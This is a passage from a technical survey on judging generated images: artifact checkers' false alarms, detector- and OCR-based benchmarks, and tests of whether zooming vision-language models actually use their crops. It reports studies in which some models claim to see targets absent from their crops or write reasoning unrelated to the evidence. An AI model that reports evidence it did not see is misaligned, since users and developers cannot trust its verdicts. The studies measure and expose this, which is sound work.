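Because any single alarm flags the picture, even careful checkers can produce many false alarms together. If each of n independent checks wrongly flags a share f of sound images, the share that gets at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 14 checks each have a 2% error rate and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. HAD has 14 kinds of defect and AIGC-HA has 40, and each additional crop adds another chance of error.

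| Number of checks | 0.5% false alarms each | 2% each | 5% each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 3% | 13% | 30% |
| 14 | 7% | 25% | 51% |
| 28 | 13% | 43% | 76% |
| 40 | 18% | 55% | 87% |

Real checks are not independent. A blurred sleeve might trigger the hand, arm and "extra limb" checkers at once, but three false alarms on one image are no worse than one. The total false-alarm rate for 14 checkers would be 2% if they all made their mistakes on the same images, and 28% if no two mistakes fell on the same image. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the errors of different text judges overlap strongly. When one model was confidently wrong, the others repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. Checkers that share one VLM probably make overlapping errors too, but each is given a different question, so the only way to know the total rate is to measure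 it.

False alarms can also inflate recall. Suppose a picture has a deformed hand and the hand checker catches such defects half the time. If the other 13 checkers each have a 2% chance of a false alarm, the system flags the picture 62% of the time, and the extra 12 percentage points come from alarms about parts that are fine.

Flaws are also much rarer in practice than in Burgess and colleagues' tests, where 68% of images had them. Sheng and colleagues report flaws in 4.5 to 15.2% of images from leading generators. Only 6% of their prompts were about people, so the rate for pictures of people is probably higher. The next table applies the estimates above to 1,000 images, 100 of them flawed.

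| Judge | Flaws caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 183 | 19% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in ArtifactLens | 91 | 553 | 14% | 0.24 |
| MagicAssessor | 72 | 322 | 18% | 0.29 |

Here ArtifactLens has a lower F1 than the untuned model it improves on. Some of the 553 false alarms may be real defects that the annotators missed, but a filter that discards nearly two thirds of its images would still be hard to use. The developer could choose the examples and instructions using validation images with a realistic share of flaws, which should make the checkers raise fewer false alarms.

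Setting the checkers strictly enough takes a lot of data. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% with 14 independent checks, each could wrongly flag only 0.37% of sound images. Even if all 500 of Burgess and colleagues' validation images were sound, a checker at that rate would raise fewer than two false alarms on average, too few to distinguish it from a checker with twice the rate. Merging the checks for rare defects, which Burgess and colleagues recommend to save money, would also leave fewer chances for a false alarm.

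### Animals, objects and interactions

Burgess and colleagues also tried examples and rewritten instructions on defects that don't involve people. The table shows each model's F1 before and after these changes.

| Defect | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Animal anatomy | 0.488 → 0.676 | 0.352 → 0.612 |
| Impossible interactions | 0.456 → 0.531 | 0.229 → 0.454 |
| Object shape | 0.401 → 0.403 | 0.230 → 0.364 |

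Results on animals improved a great deal, while Gemini gained almost nothing on object shape. GPT-4o gained on all three, but it started much lower and ended below Gemini on each.

Training on far more data doesn't solve the problem either. MagicAssessor's F1 was 0.73 on human anatomy and 0.62 on animals, but only 0.41 on interactions and 0.35 on object shape. These scores don't show that MagicAssessor is weaker than the prompted models, because it was tested on a different selection of images, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also did much worse. They do suggest that a shortage of labels is not the main difficulty. MagicAssessor did far better on animals than on interactions, although animal defects appear in only about 14% of the labelled flawed images and interaction defects in 36%. It also did far better on animals than on objects, whose defects are about as common.

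Wang, Hu and colleagues blame the variety of objects. All hands share the same basic structure, but a checker for objects needs information about what a particular car's mirror or bicycle's frame should look like. Similar examples help less when the pool contains no other picture of that object. For interactions, they found that MagicAssessor had trouble distinguishing wrongly merged objects from areas of poor image quality. Crops might help, but a crop around one object can cut off the other, and Burgess and colleagues did not test crops on these defects.

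## Calling detectors, text readers and depth estimators

ArtifactLens uses an object detector only to decide where to crop, and a VLM makes every judgement. But a detector's output can also serve as evidence. If the prompt asks for two cups and the detector finds three, the judge can lower the score based on the detector's count rather than its own.

### From boxes and letters to a verdict

Suppose the prompt is "two red cups to the left of a sign reading OPEN", and the generator draws everything correctly except the lettering, which it spells OPFN.

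An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, it might return cups at 0.97 and 0.94, a sign at 0.92 and a third "cup" at 0.41, which is really a bowl in the background. A program then counts the cup boxes above a threshold. It counts two cups at a threshold of 0.9 and three at 0.3, so whether the image passes depends on the threshold.

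To check the colour, the program crops each cup, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to see whether the crop is closer to "a red cup" than to the same phrase with other colours, such as "a blue cup".

Left and right follow from the boxes. One common rule says that a cup is to the left of the sign if

x_cup < x_sign − 0.1 × (w_cup + w_sign)

where x is the centre of a box and w its width. If the nearer cup is 120 pixels wide and centred at 320, and the sign is 300 pixels wide and centred at 750, the cup's centre has to be below 708, so it passes. The margin keeps the program from calling one object "left" of another when they nearly coincide.

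Boxes don't show which object is nearer. If the prompt had specified cups in front of the sign, the judge would need a depth estimator, which gives every pixel a relative distance. The program could then compare the distances inside the boxes.

For the lettering, optical character recognition (OCR) returns each piece of text it finds, with a box around it. The program compares "OPFN" with "OPEN" by edit distance, the number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The distance is 1 and the word has four letters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

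| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Cups and a sign | Boxes for both above 0.3 | 1 |
| Exactly two cups | Two boxes above 0.9 | 1 |
| Red | "Red" fits both crops best | 1 |
| Left of the sign | 320 is below 708 | 1 |
| Reads OPEN | OCR returns OPFN | 0 or 0.75 |

An image with a misspelled sign scores 0 if every requirement has to be met. If the score is the mean across requirements, it is 0.8 when the text has to match exactly but 0.95 with partial credit, which makes the sign look almost perfect. Partial credit penalizes errors even less in long texts, where one wrong digit in a 490-character menu lowers the similarity by only 0.2%.

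### GenEval and VPEval

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) turned such checks into a benchmark with 553 short prompts. Its detector, Mask2Former, recognises the 80 types of object in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. GenEval accepts boxes with a confidence score above 0.3, or above 0.9 in the counting task, and uses the position rule above. An image passes only if everything the prompt specifies is right. Extra objects matter only in the counting task, so a picture of three books and two laptops passes when the prompt is "a photo of a book and a laptop".

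The settings strongly affect agreement with people. Raising the threshold for counting from 0.3 to 0.9 increased Cohen's kappa from 0.37 to 0.65. For prompts with two objects of different colours, cropping and greying out the background raised kappa from 0.01 to 0.49, because the other object no longer interfered with the colour check.

Ghosh and colleagues collected five human annotations for each of 1,200 images.

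| Task | GenEval agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---:|---:|
| One object | 95% | 99% |
| Two objects | 80% | 87% |
| Counting | 82% | 90% |
| Colour | 81% | 85% |
| Position | 82% | 80% |
| Two objects, two colours | 80% | 85% |
| Overall | 83% | 88% |

Agreement rose to 91% on the 860 images where all five people agreed. These are good results for a fixed routine, though the prompts were simple and named only objects the detector could recognize.

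*Visual Programming for Text-to-Image Generation and Evaluation* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2023) introduced VPEval, which handles more open-ended prompts by having GPT-3.5 Turbo write a short program for each one that calls the relevant tools. Grounding DINO finds objects, the depth estimator DPT checks "in front of" and "behind", and EasyOCR reads text. If no specialist tool fits, as with "dressed for a wedding", the program sends a question to a VLM. The final score is the average of the checks.

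Cho and colleagues report that VPEval agrees with human ratings more closely than scores from a single model do. But some of its rules are crude. For example, it compares the sizes of two objects by the areas of their bounding boxes, so a mug close to the camera can count as bigger than a car behind it.

### CIGEval lets the model choose

In GenEval and VPEval, the tools are fixed before the image is examined. CIGEval, described in *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lets a VLM choose them during the evaluation. It judges images made from a prompt together with other inputs, such as a photo to edit or a particular object to include.

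The VLM splits the task into questions, such as whether the object matches its reference photo and whether the background stayed the same. For each question, it can call four tools, which find an object's bounding box, darken everything outside a box, locate the pixels that differ between two images, and list the objects and their attributes. The VLM then scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the lowest score becomes the final score.

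In one example, an editing model had to put a specific pair of glasses into a picture. GPT-4o on its own gave the result a high score. With the tools, it isolated the glasses in both pictures and found that their shapes differed.

The table compares CIGEval with VIEScore, a method that prompts the same VLM without tools. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings.

| Task | GPT-4o, VIEScore | GPT-4o, CIGEval | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VIEScore | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CIGEval |
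|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image from a text prompt | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.422 | 0.435 |
| Image from a control signal, such as an outline | 0.497 | 0.540 | 0.284 | 0.375 |
| Swapping in a given object | 0.480 | 0.519 | −0.045 | 0.486 |
| Combining two given objects | 0.452 | 0.493 | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| Average of seven tasks | 0.446 | 0.463 | 0.252 | 0.378 |

With CIGEval's tools, GPT-4o's average agreement with human raters rose slightly, from 0.446 to 0.463. Wang, Yang and colleagues stress that this nearly matches the 0.470 between human raters. For images made from a text prompt alone, the usual case for a judge, the gain was only 0.004. CIGEval helps mainly when the judge has to compare pictures, and it helps the weaker model more.

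Some of the gain may also come from splitting the task into questions. The list of objects isn't independent evidence, because GPT-4o writes it. The study measured only how well images matched their instructions, so it doesn't show whether the tools help find artifacts.

The researchers had GPT-4o work through 60% of the benchmark and kept the 2,274 runs whose scores were close to the human ratings. Training the smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on these runs further raised its correlation on the remaining images, from 0.346 to 0.463. They did not test a model trained on the same ratings without tools, so the improvement may partly reflect learning how people score.

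Later systems leave even more decisions to the model. In *Open Evaluation Agent* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent tests a whole generator by writing new prompts based on earlier results. It needs about 400 samples instead of thousands.

### SpatialReward checks first and reasons afterwards

*SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a reward model for the layout of generated images that combines fixed checks with reasoning. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B first splits the prompt into constraints, which can include things that must not appear. For the example above, the constraints would be two cups, red, left of the sign, and the text OPEN on the sign.

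Specialist programs then check each constraint. The score for counting is

exp(−|number found − number requested|)

so three cups instead of two get 0.37. No cups at all get 0.14, the same as four, although a separate check for presence gives 0 in that case. The score for depth works the same way, using each object's rank from near to far.

For text, the program multiplies the similarity of the letters by the share of the text's box that lies inside the object's box. If the sign should read OPEN, OPFN scores 0.75, or 0.375 if half of its box lies outside the sign's box. A correctly spelled OPEN on one of the cups scores 0. Many text benchmarks would miss this placement error because they compare only the words.

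In the last step, Qwen2.5-VL receives the boxes and the earlier scores, reasons about each spatial relation and gives its own score. This helps with distinctions such as "above" and "inside", which box geometry handles badly. The total is the sum of the scores for required relations minus the scores for forbidden ones. As the formula is written, the tools' scores affect the total only through Qwen's score, so the 0.75 for OPFN may not lower the total.

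On 500 images whose layouts people had labeled correct or incorrect, SpatialReward classified 79% correctly, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the labels. The best of four other reward models, VisionReward, reached 74% and 0.55. The comparison doesn't include Qwen2.5-VL without the detectors, so it doesn't show how much the detectors contribute.

Zhou and colleagues did remove the detectors in a different test, in which they used the reward to train image generators. Removing the detectors lowered the generator's GenEval score from 95% to 70%. Removing the reasoning instead lowered it only to 94%, but lowered the score on their own harder benchmark from 37% to 28%. Both benchmarks use detectors to score images, so they favour a reward that does the same.

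### Detectors reject many good images

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human annotations to see whether GenEval still works on newer generators. The table shows the share of images that GenEval and people each accepted for six of the eight generators. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval if always wrong on 17% |
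|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 54% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 65% |
| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% | 75% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 78% |

GenEval ranked BAGEL above Gemini, although people clearly preferred Gemini's images. GenEval rejected about 25% of Gemini's images, while people rejected only 7%, so at least 72% of GenEval's rejections were wrong.

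Kamath and colleagues conclude that the detector judges newer generators' pictures less accurately because they look less and less like its training photographs. But the gap between GenEval's scores and people's could grow even if the detector were no worse than before. In 2023, GenEval disagreed with people on 17% of images. If it still rejects 17% of the correct images and accepts 17% of the incorrect ones, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out for a generator that is right about half the time. When a generator is almost always right, nearly all the errors are wrongly rejected images, so GenEval's score is too low. This assumption predicts GenEval's score to within four points for all eight generators, so much of the growing gap may come from better generators rather than a worse detector.

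*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow complex prompts, found a similar rate of wrong rejections. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 EPIC images that GenEval had rejected and accepted 190 (84%). GPT-5.5 may have overlooked some errors, but the figure fits the human results for Gemini. *DynEval* (2026), a competing evaluation method, also names dependence on the detector as GenEval's typical failure.

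Unusual scenes cause some of the detectors' errors. GenEval's detector missed a dining table in one of BAGEL's pictures, probably because dining tables in COCO usually have chairs or people around them. It also labelled a toothbrush floating above a bus as a bird, with a confidence of 0.43. Detectors can therefore also be biased towards what usually appears in a scene, so calling one doesn't entirely remove that bias from a judge's assessment.

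Ghosh and colleagues describe other errors. When objects of the same type overlap, the detector may merge them into one box and count too few. It can also draw several boxes around one object, which is why counting needs a high threshold. It makes mistakes on simple drawings such as clip art, and the hole in a ring-shaped object can cause errors in the colour check. They give examples of these errors but don't say how common each one is.

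GenEval's position rule can reject a correct picture even when every box is accurate. Suppose the prompt asks for a suitcase under a table, and the picture shows a suitcase 300 pixels high on the floor beneath a table 400 pixels high including its legs. Their centres are 50 pixels apart vertically, but the rule requires 70, so it would reject the picture.

Kamath and colleagues replaced the detector with a VLM that answers one question about each part of the prompt. Their method, Soft-TIFA, combines the probabilities the VLM gives to the correct answers with a geometric mean, so one clear failure pulls the whole score down. In their example, a picture that was right except for the numbers of bicycles and cows had an ordinary mean of 0.71 but a geometric mean of 0.01. With Qwen3-VL-8B, Soft-TIFA scored a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time. It was much too strict about actions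 such as "chasing", accepting 31% where people accepted 65%.

### A malformed hand is still a hand

Detectors make the opposite mistake with artifacts and overlook them. A detector is meant to recognize a hand despite differences in pose, lighting and shape, so it will usually put a box labelled "hand" around one with six fingers. The box shows only that a hand is present. GenEval can't count fingers because its detector has no category for them.

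Kamath and colleagues told annotators to judge separately whether an image matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed. A picture of two dogs, one with two faces, counted as correct for the prompt "two dogs". GenEval measures only whether the image matches the prompt. A detector can find malformed bodies if its developers train it on labelled defects, as HADM's did.

### Reading the text that is there

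Getting an accurate transcription of the text in an image is difficult, even though text looks like the easiest case for a tool because each letter is either right or wrong. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of generators on text-heavy images, cites an earlier finding that OCR programs misread characters, while VLMs silently correct wrong ones. An OCR program that uses a language model to choose between similar letters could also correct errors, for example by reporting OPFN as OPEN.

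Misreading makes a correct sign fail. Silent correction is more harmful to a judge looking for flaws, because it lets a misspelled sign pass and nothing in the verdict shows the error.

*UltraText Bench* has 432 prompts in English and Chinese, each specifying 4 to 12 pieces of text. It uses Alibaba's Q-Judger instead of OCR. Q-Judger receives the image and a list of all the requested text, and rates the accuracy, completeness, readability and placement of the text in the image.

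GPT Image 2 averaged 99.35 out of 100, and 84% of its images got full marks on everything. The model may be that good, but Q-Judger was given the correct text while reading the images, which made it more likely to read flawed text as correct. One image with full marks contained visibly degraded small characters. A chat-screen image got zero for accuracy and completeness, although it contained much of the requested text. Ten people helped evaluate the scores, but the paper reports neither their agreement with Q-Judger nor an error rate.

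A safer method is to have the reader transcribe the image without seeing the requested text, then have a program compare the transcription with the requested text. LongText-Bench, an earlier test, does this with a VLM. GPT-6 Astra now reads ordinary text as well as people do, but misspelled text is harder because the most likely word is not the one in the image. A developer could print known misspellings on signs, run the reader on them and count how many it corrects.

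### When the judge and the tool disagree

If the judge counts two cups and the detector counts one, the system should not automatically accept either count. GenEval's record on Gemini's images shows that always trusting the detector would reject many good pictures. But if the judge's count always overrides the detector's, calling the detector is pointless, especially where the judge tends to answer from expectation rather than from the image.

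A failure to detect something is usually weaker evidence than a detection. The detector may have missed a second cup because it is partly hidden, drawn in an unusual style or scored just below the confidence threshold. The judge can lower the threshold, check for a second box and inspect a crop of the area where the cup seems to be. If the detector reports too many cups, the judge can view each box separately and discard duplicates and bowls mistaken for cups.

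To check the text on a sign, the judge should enlarge it and spell it out letter by letter, without the intended wording in its prompt. If OCR reads OPFN and the judge reads OPEN, I would lean towards OCR, because a reader that corrects spelling is unlikely to turn a real word into a meaningless one. If OCR reads 0PEN with a zero, an OCR error is more likely.

For spatial relations, the judge's answer should count for more than the box rule's when the objects overlap or the camera angle is unusual. If the boxes are well apart and the labels are correct, simple arithmetic determines left and right, so the box rule should prevail.

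When a second look is inconclusive, a filter can discard the image, a repair loop should leave the object unchanged, and a benchmark can send the case to a person.

None of the four systems above comes with a published test of rules like these. A developer can test such rules by having people label a sample of disagreements for each kind of check and recording how often the tool was right. With 100 labelled cases, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The sample should come from the current generator, because a rejection that was usually right for Stable Diffusion 2.1 is usually wrong for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

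## Testing whether the judge uses what the crop shows

A judge can request a close-up of a hand, describe it and then give the verdict it would have given anyway. Its written reasoning doesn't prove that it used the crop, because a model can write "the close-up confirms five fingers" whatever the close-up shows. A better test is to let the model request a region as usual, return a different picture and check whether the answer changes.

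A test can replace the correct crop with one from elsewhere in the same image, a blurred copy or a black rectangle. If accuracy stays the same, the judge didn't need the crop. If accuracy falls, the judge may have needed it, but the replacement may also have misled the judge or disrupted its work. Telling these explanations apart requires another run with the cropping tool switched off.

### A causal audit of six models

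In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (August 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues ran this test on six open models that can zoom, using five benchmarks of questions about small details in photographs: V\*, HR-Bench in a 4K and an 8K version, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite. They intervened at three levels:

1. For the whole policy, they switched the zoom tool off and compared accuracy with and without it.
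2. For a whole run, they replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same image.
3. For a single step, they replaced one crop, kept everything before it fixed and measured how the probabilities of the possible answers changed.

The table shows the first two interventions on V\*. Each model could make at most 12 calls per question.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Calls per question, real → random | Random-crop runs that hit the limit |
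|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 59% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 | 85% |

DeepEyes makes about one tool call per question, but its accuracy varies by only half a point, or one question out of 191, whether it gets real crops, random crops or none. Thyme's steady score is weaker evidence about whether Thyme uses its crops, because it rarely zooms and there were few crops to replace.

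Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 30.4% when random crops replaced the ones it requested. The model scores 84.2% without any crops, so the benefit of real crops accounts for only about 7 of the 61 points lost. When a random crop didn't show what the model had requested, it often tried again until it reached the call limit, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong. When the researchers told the model to answer at the limit, accuracy with random crops rose to 73.0%, so unfinished runs explain about 43 points. The other 11 are harm from the random crops, because 73.0% is still below the model's score without zooming.

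The score also depends on what replaces the crop. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black crops, about twice its score with random ones. In one example, it treated the black crop as a technical fault and answered from the original image. A random crop looks like the result of a badly placed box, which gives the model a reason to keep trying.

### Visual Evidence Gain

The single-step test gives a more precise measure. For a multiple-choice question, let g be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. The researchers calculate g before the crop, after the real crop and after a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is then

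VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

Suppose the question is how many fingers the barista is holding up, and the correct answer is three.

| Moment | Probability of "three" | Most likely wrong answer | g |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the crop | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| After the real crop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After a random crop | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The real crop raised g by 0.60 and the random one raised it by 0.15, so VEG is 0.45. The 0.15 is the effect of zooming at all, for example because the model becomes more confident in its first guess. The starting value of g cancels out of the formula, but it is needed to measure this effect. VEG is negative if the real crop leaves the model further from the correct answer than a random one does.

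Wang, Peng and colleagues averaged over three random crops per call and reported these results on V\*:

| Model | Increase in g, real crop | Increase in g, random crop | Mean VEG | Calls with VEG near zero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

An irrelevant crop moved DeepEyes towards the correct answer almost as much as the real one did. For Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, VEG averaged 0.55 on calls where g was not already above 0.95 beforehand. On the other 64% of its calls, the crops added almost nothing. Crops could also mislead Qwen3-VL-8B, since its VEG averaged −0.20 in runs that ended with a wrong answer.

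The researchers name two failure modes. In "calling without looking", either g was above 0.95 before the first crop or every crop had a VEG below 0.01. In "looking without planning", a crop helped, but the model either kept zooming after g had passed 0.95 or reached the call limit. They call the remaining runs with crops "calibrated".

| Model | No crop | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Accuracy gain from the tool | Part from calibrated runs |
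|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

Wang, Peng and colleagues conclude that a minority of runs produces most of the benefit. This partly follows from their definitions. They calculate g from the correct answer, so if a run starts above 0.95, the model was already sure of the right answer and had little to gain. "Calling without looking" therefore covers both a model that double-checks a correct answer and one that ignores its crops. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly double-checks and DeepEyes mostly ignores its crops, although about 70% of each model's runs carry the same label. Double-checking wastes computation but doesn't make a verdict less trustworthy.

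### Gains and harms during training

A model can also improve during training with a zoom tool without getting much better at using it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool, rewarding only correct answers. At regular intervals, they tested each model on six sets of questions with the tool on and off. They then sorted the questions whose outcome changed into four groups:

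| Without the tool | With the tool available | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right after zooming | Call gain |
| Wrong | Right without zooming | Schema gain |
| Right | Wrong after zooming | Call harm |
| Right | Wrong without zooming | Schema harm |

The "schema" is the description of the tool in the prompt, which can affect an answer even if the model never uses the tool. The tool's net effect is the two gains minus the two harms. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without the tool, and the tool brings nine call gains, one schema gain, four call harms and two schema harms, the model ends with 64 right, a net gain of four from 16 changed outcomes.

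Most of the improvement from training also appeared with the tool off. Average accuracy without the tool rose from 48.4% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. Models trained without the tool reached 64.4% and 67.8%, so the improvement in answering directly did not come from learning to zoom. This agrees with Helm and Gurevych's result for earlier zooming models.

Ma and colleagues attribute 30% of the total change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL to the tool. These figures add up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so they aren't shares of the improvement. The tool's contribution was negative for Qwen3-VL because its advantage, about eight points before training, shrank as the model got better at answering without it. In both models, training reduced the harms, while the gains levelled off or fell. A small bonus for correct answers that used the tool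 increased both call gains and call harms in Qwen2.5-VL.

The researchers also examined 370 questions on three of the benchmarks that the trained Qwen2.5-VL always got wrong without the tool and still got wrong with it. It hadn't zoomed on 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of those, it should have zoomed on 82. On the 99 questions where it had zoomed, 52 crops missed the target, 37 showed enough to answer and 10 showed a target that was still hard to make out. A checklist might reduce the missing and misplaced crops, but it won't help a judge that misreads a good crop.

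### Questions that need a crop

V\* is a weak test of whether a model uses its crops, because the models can answer most of its questions from the whole picture. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 harder questions about crowded scenes such as streets, bookshelves and maps. In 99% of the questions, the target takes up no more than 1% of the image. The researchers tested nine models on these questions with real crops, black crops and no tool, and on V\* with real and black crops.

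| Model | VisualNeedle, no tool | VisualNeedle, black crops | VisualNeedle, real crops | V\*, black crops | V\*, real crops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% | 84.3% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% | 75.9% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 8.3% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 85.3% | 92.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored 31.2% with real crops and 8.3% with black ones, so most of its correct answers depended on what the crops showed. That 23-point gap is larger than the benefit of zooming, which was 17 points, because GPT-5.4 scored 14.3% with no tool. The 6-point drop from no tool to black crops amounts to only 18 questions, and the black-crop score comes from a single run.

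Finding the target was not enough to answer correctly. GPT-5.4 requested at least one crop containing the whole target in 77% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 78%, but Gemini answered far more questions correctly. In those runs, GPT-5.4 needed about two crops to reach the target and then made almost ten more, while Gemini made fewer than two more. GPT-5.4 may have misread good crops, or its crops may have been too loose, since a crop of half the picture counts as containing the target but barely enlarges it.

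### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains much of the contrast between these studies. GPT-5.4 lost about a fifth of its correct answers on V\* and almost three quarters on VisualNeedle when black crops replaced the real ones. Pixel Reasoner shows the same pattern in the causal audit, where random crops lowered its score by 2 points on V\* and 15 on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

But DeepEyes seems not to use its crops, even when they could help. On VisualProbe it scored 42.9% with real crops and 44.2% with random ones. Difficulty doesn't explain this result, because DeepEyes had plenty of room for improvement and Qwen3-VL-8B gained almost 12 points from zooming on the same questions.

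A broken tool also affects some models much more than others. On HR-Bench, black crops lowered Gemini 3 Flash from 86.0% to 84.0%, but Qwen3.5-Plus from 90.5% to 38.5%. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 47.5% from the question alone, without the image, so the black crops must have disrupted its reasoning as well as removing evidence. Chen and colleagues allowed 100 calls per question, against 12 in the audit, which may be one reason why the large Qwen3-VL lost only 7 points on V\* while the scores of smaller models in the same family collapsed.

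### When a crop misses its target

Accuracy reveals little about how a model interprets a crop. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced models' first crop on V\* with either a close-up of the target or a random crop without it. They then recorded whether the model reported seeing the target in the text it wrote immediately afterward. FaithTwI is their own model.

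| Model | Target present, but model denies it | Target absent, but model reports it |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes falsely reported seeing the target in 98% of black images, probably because its answer was already set. It gave an answer before the crop arrived on 88% of questions, and in 95% of those cases its final answer was the same. When researchers repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without the tool rose from 72% to 83%. As it came to need the crops less, it stopped using what they showed, and its rate of false reports rose from 52% to 100%.

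CodeV makes the opposite mistake, denying that it saw the target in 88% of the crops that showed it. *CodeV* (2025) describes a reward for crops that clearly contain the target. Training with this reward taught the model where to zoom, but rewarding well-placed crops evidently doesn't teach a model to read them. When a crop misses the target, CodeV usually zooms again, which looks careful, but its frequent denials of visible targets suggest that it isn't really checking.

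*FaithEyes* (2026) tells the model whether each crop was helpful and scales the reward by the share of helpful crops. Using a much stronger model to assess the crops made tool use more faithful but left accuracy essentially unchanged, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the improvement.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained FaithTwI on questions that the current model answers better when it also gets the correct crop. About 23% of the candidate questions passed this test. They also rewarded the model for answering easy questions correctly without zooming. Training began with 1,000 worked examples, some of which show the model detecting that a crop missed the target and zooming again. After a crop of the wrong region, FaithTwI zoomed again 92% of the time.

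The worked examples did more to prevent false reports than the choice of questions, which the researchers emphasize. Without the examples, FaithTwI reported targets that weren't there in 96% of cases, compared with 7% without the question selection and the extra reward. Removing the selection and reward together did lower accuracy on HR-Bench 8K, from 77.3% to 71.9%.

### Running the test on an image judge

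All of these studies test question answering, where the question usually names its target, such as a glove or a cart. A judge searching for an unnamed flaw may behave differently. A judge biased toward counting five fingers is at particular risk of DeepEyes's error, because it may reach a verdict of "no flaw" before it receives the close-up.

No published study appears to have tested a judge of generated images by replacing its crops. The closest results come from Liang and colleagues, who used centre crops as a comparison for a judge trained on photographs, and from tests of the video judge VR-Thinker with random frames.

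A developer could run the test on pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as SalArt-VQA's 119 edited pictures and their originals. Suppose the original shows a hand with five fingers and the edited version shows six. The test would go as follows:

1. Run the judge on each picture until it requests a crop that contains the hand.
2. Continue from that point twice, returning the five-fingered hand once and the six-fingered hand once, while the whole image stays the same. Any later crop of the hand has to match the first.
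3. Record the verdicts, and force one if the judge reaches its call limit.
4. Run the judge again without the tool, to see whether zooming helps at all.

These invented results show what to look for:

| Whole image | Crop | Flagged by a judge that uses crops | Flagged by a judge that ignores them |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Five fingers | Five fingers | 5% | 5% |
| Five fingers | Six fingers | 70% | 5% |
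| Six fingers | Five fingers | 15% | 30% |
| Six fingers | Six fingers | 80% | 30% |

Changing only the crop changes the share of images the first judge flags by 65 percentage points, whichever whole image it sees, but has no effect on the second judge. This swap is a better test than a random or black crop because the judge still gets the region it requested, so the result doesn't look like a tool failure.

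The developer only has to control what the tool returns, so the test also works on closed models, as Chen and colleagues' black crops did with GPT-5.4. VEG also requires the probabilities of the possible answers. Its formula applies directly to a judge that answers "flawed" or "sound". If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, the developer can compare the probability-weighted scores after the two crops, or average the scores from repeated runs if the probabilities aren't available.

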